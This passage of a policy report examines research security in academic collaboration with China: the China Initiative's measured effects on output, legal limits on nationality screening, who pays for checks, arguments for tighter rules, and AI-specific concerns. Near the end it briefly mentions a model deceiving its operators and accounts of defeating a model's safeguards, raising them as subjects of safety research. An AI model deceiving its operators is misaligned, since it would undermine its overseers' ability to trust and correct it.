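The researchers compared how the output of two groups of scientists changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution in 2010–2014. The second was 78,086 scientists whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of grants, does not affect the comparison.

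Before the investigations, the scientists with Chinese co-authors averaged 5.9 papers a year in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, and the others averaged 3.0. Afterwards the averages were 5.8 and 3.0. After the researchers adjusted for earlier productivity and other differences, the group with Chinese ties had lost 2.1% of its output relative to the other group, or about one paper per scientist every eight years. The drop in citations was much larger, at about 10%, so the papers they still published seem to have had less influence.

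According to disclosed cases, only 214 scientists had come under investigation by July 2021. The group with Chinese ties was more than 160 times as large, so if the investigations caused the decline, most of its members suffered indirectly. In 12 interviews, scientists described losing NIH money, less access to Chinese students and collaborators, and reluctance to start new projects with China. Some lost time because they had to change their subject. Jia and colleagues also found that Asian scientists in the group were affected more.

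The pandemic complicates the result because China's lockdowns may have hurt researchers with Chinese partners most. But the gap between the groups began to change in 2019, before the pandemic, and the decline was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. The China Initiative began in the same year as the investigations, so the study probably measures their combined effect. Part of the fall in citations might also come from Chinese colleagues citing the Americans less, rather than from worse science.

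In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, and said the agency was working with universities to repair relationships, according to *Pandora's Box* (2024). Some scientists thought the statement did not go far enough. The effects of the renewed scrutiny in 2025 and 2026 could be larger or smaller than those found in the two PNAS studies, which use earlier data.

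### Screening by nationality and by affiliation

An institution can screen people by their citizenship or by their affiliations, meaning their employers, funders and co-authors. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, so a university generally cannot justify rejecting an applicant for being Chinese, even if its security concerns are sincere. A rule against anyone with a current post at a military university applies to every nationality, but it may affect Chinese people most. A court could treat that as indirect discrimination, which the university can defend if the rule is a proportionate way to protect its research.

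The Act makes exceptions for nationality rules that come from legislation or ministers, and for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. This is why the government's ATAS clearance scheme can exempt Americans but not Chinese citizens. A research office that adopted the same rule on its own initiative would have a much weaker legal defence.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who works for a foreign state. Charles Lieber, the American chemist who hid a contract with a Chinese university, would have passed a nationality check, but a search for other employers might have caught him. Tom Morgan of the law firm CMS told Wonkhe that approaches aimed at particular countries carry a higher risk of both discrimination and "compromising research security".

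Screening by affiliation still affects some groups more than others. If a university had flagged everyone in Jia's sample with a Chinese co-author, it would have flagged 53% of the scientists whose surnames suggested Asian heritage and 27% of the rest. But more than 70% of the people flagged would not have had such surnames, and the university could have asked each person flagged about a specific collaboration. When people are flagged for their nationality, there is no specific conduct to ask them about.

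A system that ignores countries altogether would also have a drawback. *New report finds legislation to protect national security may prove ineffective*, published in 2022 by the British higher education think tank HEPI, warned that officials could be overwhelmed if they treated an American or German company like a state-controlled firm in a sanctioned country, and might then miss the riskier deals. A university can avoid this problem without treating a person's nationality as a warning sign by considering where a partner institution is and who controls it.

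### Who pays for the checks

British universities pay for most of their own checks. In 2023 Times Higher Education's *Research security checks ‘cost universities £11 million a year’* put the total at £11 million a year. Split evenly among 155 institutions, about the number the government's advice team has worked with, that would be £71,000 each, or roughly the cost of one specialist. Academics also contribute their time, and 45% of respondents to Digital Science's 2024 survey said they spent more of it on research security than five years earlier, according to Times Higher Education.

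Many universities can't easily spend more on safeguards, since 45% of those in England forecast a deficit for 2025/26. The Russell Group says universities lose money on research and on teaching British students, and cover the losses with international students' fees. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* cites a Financial Times analysis that found Chinese students' fees made up about 10% of Russell Group universities' revenue in 2023–24. A university may therefore rely on Chinese students' fees to help pay for its checks on Chinese partners. Times Higher Education's *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (2026) reported that MPs and research managers responded to the MI5 alert by calling for more resources as well as tougher measures.

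A Canadian fund launched in 2022 gives universities Ca$125 million (about £74 million) over five years for safeguards, divided according to how much research each university does. Moore wrote in 2023 that universities had used it to secure laboratories, improve their cyber defences and hire investigators. In 2024, Moore added that Canadian colleagues called the fund "transformational" and that it helped them continue working with partners around the world. Because larger research universities get more, a small one with a single strong AI group may still struggle to afford an analyst.

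In 2024 the US National Science Foundation committed $67 million over five years to a centre that gives universities tools and advice for assessing risks. American universities still have to pay for much of the training, record-keeping and checking that federal rules require.

Moore, speaking for universities that would receive the money, asked MPs in June 2026 for about £100 million over three or four years, or £25–33 million a year. That is two to three times the 2023 estimate of what universities spend on checks, but about 0.15% of the £20 billion a year that the government had planned to spend on research. Christopher Smith of UKRI, a public funder that might have to provide the money, doubted that Britain should copy Canada, which has a different number of universities. He called security an "absolute obligation" that universities must prioritise within their budgets.

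The RUSI commentary goes further and suggests that governments compensate universities when China retaliates politically by cutting student numbers or stopping joint research. To qualify, universities would have to diversify their income and check their partners. Otherwise, compensation could encourage them to remain dependent on China. The proposed scheme might have made it easier for Sheffield Hallam to resist pressure over Laura Murphy's research.

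### The case for tighter rules

In October 2026 the US House Select Committee on the CCP answered four common objections to tighter rules: that the rules threaten academic freedom, restrict innovation, create too much paperwork, and are unnecessary because universities can police themselves.

The committee's evidence is strongest against self-policing. The committee released more than 700 pages of records from the National Science Foundation's inspector general on cases that federal investigators had uncovered. The records describe hidden jobs in China, payments from Chinese institutions and repeated failures to disclose them. Some cases spanned several years, grants and universities. A researcher who leaves a paid job off one form may have been careless, but that is much harder to believe when the same job is missing from several.

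Supporters can answer the objection about academic freedom by pointing out that the SIRA Act would restrict only what researchers do with federal awards. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, argues that taxpayers should not fund collaborations with organisations that their own government considers security risks. To address the paperwork, the committee proposes using the same standards across the government, which could be simpler than learning each funder's rules. The committee would also reward universities that voluntarily adopt strong safeguards.

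The argument about innovation depends on comparing two kinds of loss. Researchers who lose a harmless collaboration can often find another partner or publish later, but nobody can take back a useful technology once a rival army has it, and the advantage may last for years. Sam Dunning cited the joint papers on drone swarms to MPs as an example, because Russia reportedly sends soldiers to China for drone training. If that knowledge were used in the war in Ukraine, the people harmed would be soldiers and civilians who had no say in the collaboration.

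Tighter rules also don't necessarily ruin a country's science. QS Insights notes that critics expected the French and German security schemes to damage innovation, yet both countries still rank highly in research. They might have done better without the schemes.

The American records do not show that broad bans are worthwhile. They concern people whom investigators already had reason to examine, so they prove that some researchers deliberately hide their ties but do not show how many harmless collaborations a ban would end. The argument that America loses its advantage by collaborating is also weaker in subjects where China is ahead.

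### Where the experts disagree

In November 2026, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* presented opposing expert views on whether America should be more open or closed to Chinese science. Collaboration can do both, because the same project may help America produce a better paper and China build a better weapon. The practical disagreement is over how often that happens and how much each outcome matters.

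If 20 of the 10,000 partnerships in the earlier example were harmful, a university that ended every flagged partnership would lose about 36 harmless ones for each harmful one it stopped. This policy is worthwhile only if a harmful partnership does at least 36 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. The ratio would fall to 3.5 if 200 were harmful and rise to about 357 if 2 were. Two people who agree about the value of science and the danger from China could still disagree about the policy, because nobody knows what share of partnerships are harmful.

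They could also disagree about what China would learn without the partnership. Ending a project achieves little if the same method appears in a public paper a month later, but it may achieve a lot if the partner was learning how to make the method work. The answer probably differs between projects, which is a reason to judge them individually if there are enough skilled staff.

ISDP (2026), a Stockholm think tank, argues that openness and security strengthen each other, and that talk of balancing them leads researchers to see security as an obstacle to their work. Canada's experience gives this some support, since analysts who can investigate a partner properly may let a university accept projects it would otherwise refuse out of caution. But better checks can't remove every conflict, because a university that ends a productive partnership with a military institute still gives up some good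 research for security.

### What is different about AI

A safeguard that drives away an AI researcher can cause the loss it was meant to prevent, because the researcher takes tacit knowledge with them. The Turing Institute's research centre recommended retaining domestic talent as part of research security, TechRadar reported. In the United States, students from China earned 17% of all science and engineering doctorates in 2020, and about 87% of such graduates have stayed to work there. Even a modest change in the share who stay would matter to AI groups that recruit them.

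In the survey by Xie and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists were much more likely than other respondents to consider avoiding federal grants. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how afraid people were. If AI professors give up federal money out of fear, the funders' disclosure rules no longer apply to their work, so the government knows less about it.

Some prominent researchers have left the United States. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of Peking University's AI institute. Global Times' *Pentagon’s ‘national security’ audit deadline for US universities* (2026) cites Yang Zhilin, who studied in Pittsburgh and leads the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and argues that the Pentagon's review will make America less attractive. Global Times is a Chinese state outlet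 with an interest in that conclusion, though it concedes that personal ambition plays a part. These two cases don't show how many people have left because of security rules.

Restrictions can also make research tools harder to use. At the June hearing, the MP Justin Madders recalled that the computer scientist Wendy Hall had called British limits on using open Chinese AI models quite restrictive. Moore could not say whether the criticism was fair. Such limits would affect universities more than large companies, since academics often need models with weights they can download and examine, and many of the best such models come from China.

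Rivals have an unusual reason to cooperate on AI safety research, because if a Chinese laboratory learns how to stop its model from deceiving its operators, people in other countries are safer too. Governments have recognised some shared interests, as when the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a year later Britain chose four other fields for scientific cooperation with China: health, agriculture, climate and environment, and planetary science and astronomy. A British group that wants to study AI safety with a Chinese university therefore cannot point to any such official encouragement.

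Some safety work is dual use. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could help an army, and a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Other work, such as agreeing on how to test for deception or report accidents, carries much less risk. Researchers from rival countries could do much of this lower-risk work with public models and publish the results, without giving each other access to unreleased systems. Without a waiver, the proposed SIRA Act would stop an American group from using a federal award even for this work if its partner were at a listed university such as Fudan.
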